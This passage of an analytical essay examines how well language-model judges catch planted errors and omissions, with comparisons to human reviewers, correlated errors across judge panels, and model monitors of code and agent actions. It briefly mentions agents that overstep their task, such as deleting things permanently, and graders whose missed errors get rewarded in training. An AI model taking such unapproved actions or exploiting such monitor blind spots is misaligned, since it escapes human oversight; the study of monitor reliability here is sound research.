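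That figure may not hold elsewhere. The sound answer always came first in the runs from which the researchers took the explanations, so a judge that preferred the first answer would have looked better than it was. The questions were also fairly easy, and the results differ on the 245 that at least one model had got wrong. On those, GPT-4o-mini's explanations named the error in 75% of the correct choices that the researchers checked, but it chose correctly so seldom that it gave both the right choice and the right reason only about 20% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave both about 77% of the time. The 20% and 77% figures are rough because they depend on rather few explanations.

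The researchers also tested whether verdicts were correct by luck, without relying on the judges' explanations. They padded the faulty answer to about twice its length but kept the error, so a judge that had noticed the error should not have changed its choice. GPT-4o changed its choice in a third of the pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 6%. Since the padded answer was always the faulty one, many of GPT-4o's correct choices must have depended on something other than a firm objection to the error.

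The answer "two" to the Moses question shows that the reader let the error pass, but a correct choice between two answers doesn't show whether the reader noticed the error. An overall verdict on a paper doesn't show this either, because a reviewer may reject the paper for a bad reason without noticing the error that justifies rejecting it.

### How many planted errors do human reviewers find?

Medical journals ran this kind of experiment long before language models existed. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither removing the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports reliably changed that number. But reviewers who couldn't see the names were less likely to recommend rejection.

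Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, another medical journal. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of academic publishing, gives the main results. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each of three altered papers, which each had nine major and five minor errors. On average, they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors in each paper, or 29% to 33%.

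Human reviewers differ a lot in how many errors they catch. Callaham found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as those with poor ratings. Training seems to help less. A review by Cochrane, which assesses medical research, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

Human reviewers may have noticed some of the errors they didn't report. One participant in a *BMJ* test with eight planted errors wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had told the journal the paper would probably never be publishable. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. Any other planted errors the reviewer had noticed would count as missed.

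If many reviewers stop like this, percentages from different experiments aren't comparable. Someone who always stops after three errors will find 100% of three but 33% of nine. The models in the astrophysics and machine-learning tests don't seem to have worked this way. Finding one error in a paper did little to predict whether a system would find another, and the severity of the other errors in a copy made no measurable difference. But each altered copy had only four planted errors, so those tests can't show what a model would do with nine.

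These experiments don't show that models now review better than people, even though GPT-5.5 caught 61% or 81% of planted errors and human reviewers caught about 25% to 33%. The medical reviewers were judging whether a journal should publish a study, and a study's weaknesses are often in its design. Most of the errors planted for the models were contradictions, wrong numbers and faulty equations, which a program can search for line by line. The human results also don't show how many sound passages the reviewers criticised. When the task was to find a break in a paper's logic, ProReviewer's rate was 27%, about the same as the human rates. That task is a little closer to the medical reviewers' task, but the papers and the errors were again different.

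There is even less evidence on natural errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* mentions a study in which human reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. That is a little lower than the rates for planted errors, but reporting deficiencies are usually omissions rather than incorrect statements.

To compare people and models properly, researchers would have to send the same altered papers to both, tell both to list every error they noticed, and count the unfounded objections as well. Zubeldia and colleagues have published their planted errors, so the remaining step is to recruit astrophysicists. For now, we can say only that a good model with detailed instructions finds many contradictions that a human referee would probably not report, though we don't know whether the referee would have noticed them.

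## Do models notice what has been left out?

Suppose a patient tells a doctor that she is allergic to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and the note of the visit doesn't mention it. Every sentence in the note is true and reads normally, so there is no wrong word for a careful reader to stop at, as there is with "Moses" in the question about the Ark. To notice the missing allergy, a reader has to work out what the note should contain and check for each item.

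As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a reviewer, human or machine, can only check the items they think of, even if they could judge every item perfectly. They may spot a particular gap, but they can't be certain that nothing is missing without a full list or some other guarantee of coverage.

Models are also worse at producing such a list than at judging the items on it. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 lists of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". With reasoning off, it scored 0.93 out of 1 when it judged one word at a time, but only 0.67 when it had to list all the words that fitted. With a little reasoning, it scored 0.98 on both. Reasoning helped less reliably when there was no simple rule to apply. On writing a set of tests for a computer program, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.1.

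### Can models find missing lines when they have the original?

Omissions are easiest to detect when the reviewer can compare the text with the complete original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The score out of 100 combines the share of missing lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing. The last column gives the results when the researchers put the marker "missing line" in each gap.

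| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average | Average with gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 | 52.1 |

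A short program could do this task perfectly. Reasoning raised Claude's average by less than three points and Gemini's by less than eight, although the reasoning was often several times as long as the original document.

The last three models in the table were far better at spotting inserted lines than missing ones. They scored about 99.5 on insertions in poems and at least 86 on insertions in code, and the average gap between insertions and omissions was 57 points. But the inserted lines came from Harry Potter, which makes them very easy to spot in a poem or a piece of code. Inserting lines from another poem by the same poet would be a fairer comparison and would probably narrow the gap.

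Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in how a transformer's attention works. A missing line leaves no token in the copy for the model to attend to. Scores rose when the researchers added the markers, which give the model something to attend to.

I don't think this is strong evidence, because the markers also reveal where the gaps are and how many there are. That would help any reader, whatever the cause of the difficulty. Neutral markers between all the lines, whether or not one was missing, would give the model something to attend to without revealing the answer. The missing line also has tokens in the original, so a model could start there and search the copy for a match. Claude's score of 96 on number sequences shows that attention doesn't make the task impossible. Fu and colleagues call the explanation an initial hypothesis and did not measure attention directly.

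These models are old by late-2026 standards, and their successors seem to have no published scores on this test. In June 2026, the leaderboard on the AbsenceBench web page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had models from 2025 in the top four places. The evidence on newer models comes from other tasks.

### Are omissions really six or seven times harder to catch?

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues asked models to correct 240 answer keys, each listing the words that fit a given meaning. They presented each key unchanged, with two wrong words added, and with two right words removed. Qwen2.5-7B caught 71% of the added words but restored only 10% of the missing ones. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% and restored 15%.

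The ratio doesn't hold for stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B restored 38% of the missing words, but it also added more than five unnecessary words to the average complete key, though some of these may have been valid synonyms that the reference dictionary lacked. GPT-5.1 caught 86% of the added words and restored 57% of the missing ones, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio was about the same on keys based on simple rules, where GPT-5.1 had access to all the candidate words and caught 94% and restored 64%.

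Chen and colleagues argue that GPT-5.1 is worse at finding omissions than this suggests, because it also added words to 84% of the complete keys of the first kind and 54% of the second. When they subtract these rates from the rates at which it restored missing words, little or nothing remains. But this subtraction is too harsh, because it counts any addition to a complete key as a false alarm but only the right word as a detection. A reviewer that added words at random would score well below zero. GPT-5.1 still seems worse at finding omissions than additions, but "six to seven times" is not a reliable figure for current models.

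### How did models do on clinical notes?

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In three audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the scribes' errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether a second model could catch the omissions by comparing the note with the transcript.

The researchers used simulated consultations. For each one, a model listed the facts in the transcript, other models checked the list, and the researchers used it to repair the reference note. They then made flawed copies of the note, each with one fact removed, added or altered. Removing a fact completely was hard because about a third of the facts appeared more than once in the note. Two models checked whether the fact was gone and the note still read naturally, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed.

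The main test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered fact, and 112 complete notes. The researchers first measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than its complete version, counting ties as half, so that guessing would score 0.5. Across eight simple prompts, GPT-5.4 with reasoning off scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

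In practice a reviewer has only one version of the note and must decide whether to flag it. The next table gives results for this harder task, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

| Judge | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, best simple prompt with a score | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4, best simple prompt with yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.3 |
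| Gemini 3.1 Pro, simple prompt with a score | 19.9% | 2.1% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4, told to list and check facts, high reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |

With a simple prompt, GPT-5.4 could hardly tell incomplete notes from complete ones. Asking for completeness as well as accuracy, or asking eight times and combining the answers, mostly changed how readily it objected. Fox's employer had been using a prompt that said omissions were not errors. Deleting that statement alone did not help, but deleting it and telling the model to report important omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 12%. Some of the misses therefore came from how the prompt defined the task.

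Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better with a simple prompt. Its reasoning could not be turned fully off, so the improvement could come from either the model or the small amount of reasoning. It still flagged only 20% of the notes with omissions, compared with 91% of those with added or altered facts, so GPT-5.4 is not the only model with this weakness. DeLucia and colleagues, whom Fox and colleagues cite, also found that models did little better than chance when judging whether medical chatbots' answers were complete.

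### What restored detection?

The method in the last row of the table replaces one open question with many yes-or-no questions. A model lists about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. GPT-5.4 then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

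The list helps more when the model gives a separate verdict on each fact. In a smaller set of notes, GPT-5.4 scored 0.57 on omissions with a simple prompt and 0.63 when the prompt added the list but still asked for a single score. Asking for a verdict on each fact raised this to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts into one score loses much of the gain, because a note missing one fact still contains nearly all the others. On average, complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with omissions covered 92.9%.

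The other method came from a program that automatically rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that do better. One of its prompts told the model to list the facts in the transcript and check each one. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 flagged 23% of the incomplete notes and 22% of the complete ones. With high reasoning and a new threshold for flagging, it flagged 37% and 6%. Fox and colleagues treat this as independent support for listing and checking. But a simple prompt with the same amount of reasoning ranked the incomplete notes below the complete ones just as well (0.67 for both), so the reasoning may have mattered more than the instruction.

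The separate check may have had an advantage because it resembles how the researchers built the test, which also began by listing facts from transcripts. But a cruder checklist with different prompts ranked the notes about as well. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the separate check and a simple prompt disagreed, without knowing which method had produced which answer, and agreed with the separate check every time. That physician was one of the researchers, who sell evaluation tools, so an outside reviewer would be more convincing. The separate check improved results less for Gemini. On the same notes and at the same false alarm rate, it caught 22% of omissions, compared with 17% for the simple prompt.

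Both methods nearly always failed when the missing statement still appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate check caught none of 57 such cases, and the reasoning prompt caught four. Fox and colleagues count these as omissions because the fact is usually under the wrong heading, where a busy doctor might miss it. But a judge that finds the allergy elsewhere in the note is correct to mark it as present. Excluding these cases raises the detection rates to only about 31% for the separate check and 44% for the reasoning prompt.

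The model raised many more flags on real notes from three commercial scribes. With the reasoning prompt, it flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 44% of those in which an earlier review had confirmed no error. These rates again give a d′ of about 1.2, so the model flagged notes more readily but was apparently no worse at distinguishing those with omissions from those without. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier review had missed.

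A checklist of facts from the transcript doesn't help detect invented facts, because adding something false to a note leaves all the true facts in place. The separate check scored 0.66 on added or altered facts, well below the simple prompts. To find both omissions and inventions, a reviewer has to check that the note includes the facts in the transcript and that the transcript supports everything in the note.

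### Do people miss omissions too?

People miss many omissions, but it is less clear that they miss them more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues did not test people on their notes but collected figures from other studies. In one, by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and a similar share of the factual errors. A summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* likewise reports that physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

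Readers detected a higher share of omissions in two other studies. Clinicians with the source document beside them found 50% of omissions. Twelve radiologists found 62% of the words missing from reports, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. A missing word is much easier to detect than a missing fact, because it often leaves a broken sentence.

Fox and colleagues conclude that people don't share the models' particular difficulty in noticing omissions. This conclusion rests almost entirely on the study of patient messages, which used a different task. Human reviewers caught only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in medical trials. Most of these deficiencies are omissions, so the finding is weak evidence against the conclusion. Researchers could settle the question by testing doctors on the same clinical notes and transcripts as the models.

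### Is this another case of good-enough reading?

Good-enough reading cannot fully explain why a reviewer misses the clindamycin allergy. A reviewer who checked every word of this note against the transcript would still find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, they would have to go through the transcript and look for each fact in the note, which is a different task from reading the note more carefully. Li and Futrell's measure of reading depth has the same limit, because it applies only to words on the page.

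Good-enough reading may still explain why a reviewer never looks for omissions. A note that makes sense and contains nearly everything can easily seem complete, much as "Moses" seems to fit the story of the Ark. More reasoning gives a model room to search, and it improved GPT-5.4's detection of omissions. In the clinical notes, however, it helped more with added and altered facts, so the gap between omissions and other errors widened. The gap should have narrowed if too little processing were the whole cause, although the results for added and altered facts come from only 20 pairs of notes.

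## What follows for using models to check other models?

OpenAI and Anthropic already have models check far more work than their staff could read. During training, automatic graders score the code a model writes, and the model learns from the scores. As Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), OpenAI wants these graders to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. For the code reviewer it offers to programmers, OpenAI accepts some missed mistakes to avoid false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that keeps objecting to sound code. By October 2025 that reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

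Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar system, which runs on nearly every code change at the company. Several agents look for bugs and try to verify each one before reporting it. Before Anthropic introduced the system, 16% of changes received substantive comments, and now 54% do. A person still has to approve each change.

In other cases the model's approval is final. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that decides whether a coding agent may act outside its restricted workspace. Users previously made this decision. The reviewer runs on GPT-5.4 with low reasoning. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, and it denied seven.

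*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies that used models to judge medical text or advice. Where researchers compared the models with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied a lot between tasks.

A missed error probably does the most lasting harm in training. If a grader passes a faulty answer, the model being trained gets rewarded for it, so training can remove the errors the grader catches and leave or even encourage the ones it misses.

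### Is fluent text harder to check?

Because a model mostly writes words to which it assigns high probability, a wrong name in its text will tend to fit the context, as Moses fits a question about Noah's ark better than Nixon does. Another model trained on similar text may also rate that name as plausible. If reviewers rely on plausibility, they should have trouble catching model-written errors.

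*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that releases a piece of memory and then uses it again, which is a serious security bug. A few lines before the release, the program calls a function that only deletes an item's key from an index, but an outdated comment says that it removes the whole item. A model correctly reported the bug but blamed the function with the misleading comment. The model that judged this explanation accepted it, although the code showed that it was wrong.

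To test the idea on a larger scale, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured error verifiability, which is how well a rater can tell whether a model's answer is right after reading the model's justification for it. They sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the justification. The score is the average accuracy of the raters across the four groups:

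v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

The raters were three small commercial models. Guessing scores 0.5, and right and wrong answers count equally, so a rater can't score well by accepting every answer from a model that is usually right.

Training made models much more accurate but didn't make their errors easier to spot. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model, rose by 56 percentage points between the version that had only learnt to predict text and the final one, while its verifiability barely changed. The most worrying errors are wrong answers that a rater had accepted before seeing the justification. After Tulu had learnt from example answers, the justification led raters to reject 72% of these. After Tulu was trained further on which answers people or other models prefer, that share fell to 60%. Zhu and colleagues think that preference training makes wrong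 answers more convincing.

This is plausible, but a better model's remaining mistakes also tend to be on harder questions. Sorting answers by whether a rater could judge them without help only partly controls for this, because the answers in the "hard" group can also get harder. Comparing only questions that both versions of Tulu got wrong would be a fairer test.

Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style didn't help consistently. On the school problems, three styles all lowered verifiability, by up to 0.08. This doesn't rule out fluency as the cause, since the rewritten versions were fluent too. Adding information worked better. When the rewriting model compared a mathematical answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, verifiability rose by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, verifiability rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked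 each claim.

Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 students on competition mathematics. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. They made only about 150 judgments in each condition, so this difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped. The model raters' accuracy rose from 55% to 85% with a justification. That gain is inflated because the researchers chose the problems so that models would misjudge about half of the answers without a justification.

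OpenAI has some evidence from real code. Its reviewer found known bugs less often in code written by its Codex model than in code written by people, and the rate fell faster for Codex's code when the reviewer had less room to reason. One possible reason is fluency, and another is that Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may miss the same bugs. People and models may also make different kinds of bugs.

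### How much does another reviewer add?

Suppose models produce 1,000 pieces of work, of which 50 contain a subtle error. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound pieces. These figures are invented, though 60% is about the share of planted errors that GPT-5.5 caught in the astrophysics papers.

The reviewer catches 30 errors and passes 20. It also flags about 48 of the 950 sound pieces, so fewer than four in ten of its flags are right. Among the pieces it passes, 2.2% contain an error, compared with 5% before the review.

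Now add another reviewer with the same rates. If its misses are unrelated to those of its colleague, it will catch 12 of the remaining 20 errors and leave eight. But the two may overlook the same things. If each misses a share m of the errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 40% of errors (m = 0.4) and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, the probability that both miss an error is 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.304, which leaves about 15 errors. The second reviewer catches 60% of errors on its own, but only 24% of those the first missed. It may also add as many as 45 false alarms.

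With three independent reviewers, a majority vote would catch 65% of the errors and cut the false alarms from 48 to about seven. Acting on any single objection would catch 94% of the errors but raise about 135 false alarms. Majority voting therefore mainly reduces false alarms, because it misses any error that only one reviewer noticed.

### How similar are models' mistakes?

Two accurate models will usually agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that subtracts this chance agreement:

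similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

In one study, nine models judged answers from 39 models. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also found preferences linked to model family in panels of judges, for all four families tested.

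Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. The questions may explain part of this pattern, since good models fail mainly on very hard questions and on those with a wrong answer key. The similarity measure adjusts for accuracy but not for differences in question difficulty.

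To find out what a panel of judges is worth, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families three sets of 1,000 questions about how sentences relate to each other. In one set, they had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The judges' errors on that set had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

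effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.391 between judges, nine model judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above 2.6. The corresponding number for people was between 4.0 and 5.8. On one set, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%), and on the other two sets it did worse than the best judge.

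Some of the shared errors may not be errors, though. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and chose many questions on which people disagreed. If all the models read sentences more strictly than most people did, their stricter standard would look like a shared blind spot. Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains little of the panel's shortfall, but the study measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and models may find different questions hard.

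Other panels have given similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked labels for online shopping were equivalent to 2.6, though the panel did beat every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

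These studies all asked models to classify or answer something. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the more relevant task of finding planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 samples (code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean) and then put five errors in each. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that the Claude session also found. They missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been unrelated. The correlation between their misses works out to about 0.31.

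The table applies the measured correlations to the invented example.

| Correlation | Source | Errors left after two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unrelated misses | 8 |
| 0.31 | Song, Claude and GPT | 12 |
| 0.34 | *SynthAVE*, different families | 12 |
| 0.39 | Kohli, nine judges | 13 |
| 0.53 | *SynthAVE*, same family | 14 |
| 0.60 | invented example | 15 |
| 1 | identical misses | 20 |

Song's figure covers only misses, while the others also include correct work that both judges rejected. Even so, a correlation of 0.6 looks somewhat pessimistic for models from different companies, though not for closely related ones.

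### Does it help to choose a reviewer from another family?

In the example, replacing a reviewer from the same family with one from a different family would leave about 12 errors instead of 14. If the new reviewer were weak, it could easily erase this modest gain.

It is hard to tell from Song's results whether adding a second model helps because it is different or because it is a better reviewer. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But on the 29 texts with complete results, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52%, compared with 57% for the mixed pair. That difference could be due to chance, so much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, found fewer errors on average than Claude did when Claude checked its own work in a fresh session.

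The best reviewer also seemed to depend on the material. Claude did better than the other companies' models on code, but they all did better than Claude on the tutorials. A reviewer from another family can also introduce mistakes. Song attributed about 9% of the outside models' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge, most often claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist. These figures are rough, because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand.

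A model that checks other models may gain more from working with a person than with another model. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people working alone, but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with these models reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the models did alone.

### Does a record to check against help?

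A model checking an answer doesn't have to rely on plausibility if it can look the answer up. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this on internet technical standards, which engineers publish in numbered documents. New documents often replace old ones, so an answer can quote a document correctly and still be out of date.

The researchers gave four models answers that cited one document, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of that document and a newer one on the same subject. In 48 answers, the cited document had already been replaced. When the models were also given a correct record of which documents had been replaced, each caught 47 or 48 of these. A simple program that looked up each document in the record would have caught all 48.

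Real records have gaps, so the researchers deleted half of the replacements. The next table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each model caught. The columns differ only in the line from the record.

| Model | No record | Record lists document as in force | "No replacement recorded" | Record described as an unverified note | Warning that record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
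| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Giving the models an incomplete record made all of them worse at catching errors that they could otherwise catch from the texts. This resembles a semantic illusion, because the models still had the information needed to catch the errors. But the cause may be different, since it is often sensible to trust an official record over an inference from two abstracts, and the models had no indication that this record was unreliable.

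Gemini also noticed some of the errors. When Shah and colleagues let the models report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations. The other three models rarely or never used this option.

Warnings restored most of the lost detections for every model except Gemma, but the false alarms also returned. The test included 48 answers citing documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly said the cited document had been replaced in eight cases without the record, none with the incomplete record, and eight again when the warning was added. The record was correct about all of these documents, so GPT-5.5 seems to have stopped using it after the warning rather than weighing it against the texts.

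It may therefore be better to let a program check the record and have the model judge the texts without it. The program would catch the 24 replacements still in the record. According to the table, Gemini or GPT-5.5 would catch 23 of the other 24, for a total of 47 out of 48. With Gemma, the total would be 37, compared with 29 when it was given the incomplete record with a warning. The drawback is that the models raise false alarms when they have only the texts. Shah and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but these totals can be calculated from their results.

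Written specifications can serve as records too. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a company trial in which checking code against human-written specifications made developers 90.9% more likely to adopt a model's suggestions. The adoption rate measures how useful the suggestions seemed, not how many bugs the model missed.

### What can tools confirm?

A model that can run code can test whether a suspected bug is real. OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could run code and see the whole project, not just the changed lines. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of its code reviewer's findings as incorrect. But engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it, and the figure doesn't include bugs the reviewer missed.

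Confirming reported findings can't recover an error that the reviewer never raised, but it can make it practical to use a reviewer that flags more pieces. The reviewer in the example has a d′ of about 1.9. If it kept the same sensitivity but flagged 20% of the sound pieces, it would catch about 43 of the 50 errors instead of 30. It would also raise 190 false alarms, far too many for most people to read. If a tool could dismiss nearly all of them, the extra 13 catches would mainly require more computing time.

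This works best when a finding has a clear test, such as whether a program crashes, and is less useful for a doubtful interpretation of a source. Hu and colleagues extend it to explanations of security bugs by making the model fill in a form instead of writing free prose. The form lists where the program reserves, releases and uses each piece of memory. Ordinary software can then check most of the entries against the code, and a model checks the rest.

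The method caught 87% of the reasoning errors that an ordinary model judge had missed. This comparison favours the method because it leaves out errors that the judge caught and the method missed. The method checks whether the explanation fits the code, not whether the bug exists. This check is still useful, since about 60% of the correct verdicts that the researchers examined by hand came with invented or unverifiable claims.

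Less technical remedies also raised detection in some experiments. These included having the model write out its reasoning, explicitly telling it to report errors, and using checklists of facts. Smaller batches may help too.

### Why use model reviewers at all?

Some models miss very few errors when they review work. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests reviews of code for designing computer chips, 11 of 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none, but it rejected 13% of the correct designs. Across all the models, wrongly rejected designs outnumbered missed bugs by 5.5 to one. The models gave verdicts on single modules, so they could have rejected some faulty ones for the wrong reason. Still, the main problem with reviewers like these is false alarms, and voting or a tool that confirms their findings would help more than another reviewer that is quick to find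 fault.

The realistic alternative to a model checker is often a hurried person. Anthropic introduced its code reviewer because its engineers were producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and reviewers only skimmed many changes. The system once flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught the problem. OpenAI found that people who had to approve an agent's actions one by one sometimes gave blanket permission instead. A sizable minority had approved every command that began with "python".

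A model can also reread a text from scratch without getting tired. In Song's experiment, three separate reviews by Claude found 56, 37 and 29 of the same 150 errors, so a single review can be a very misleading guide to what a model can find. Even the best pair of reviews found only 64 between them. Rereading also takes time and money, with Anthropic's code reviews averaging about 20 minutes and $15 to $25 each, though that is probably less than an experienced engineer would charge to read a large change closely.

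The strongest argument for model reviewers may be that a company can test them with planted errors as often as it likes. Few human reviewers would put up with hundreds of test documents, and they might become more careful once they knew about the test. Without such tests, a company would notice false alarms, because somebody reads the flagged work and finds nothing wrong, but few misses, because nobody rechecks the work that passed.

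OpenAI uses a model to approve or deny agents' actions. Dangerous actions were too rare in normal use to show how many the model would miss, so the company tested it on artificial cases. It correctly denied 90.3% of those in which an agent had gone too far in pursuing its task, for example by deleting something permanently.

A useful test needs only about 92 planted errors to estimate a detection rate of 60% to within ten percentage points. Giving the same errors to two reviewers also shows how many both miss, so the company doesn't have to assume how correlated their misses are. The test should include unaltered documents to measure false alarms, and the company should repeat it whenever the model or its instructions change.

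The main weakness of testing with planted errors is that they may not resemble natural ones, and detection rates also depend on which model plants them. Adding real errors discovered after a review would make the test more realistic. OpenAI tests its code reviewer on known bugs in this way, but this kind of collection includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed.
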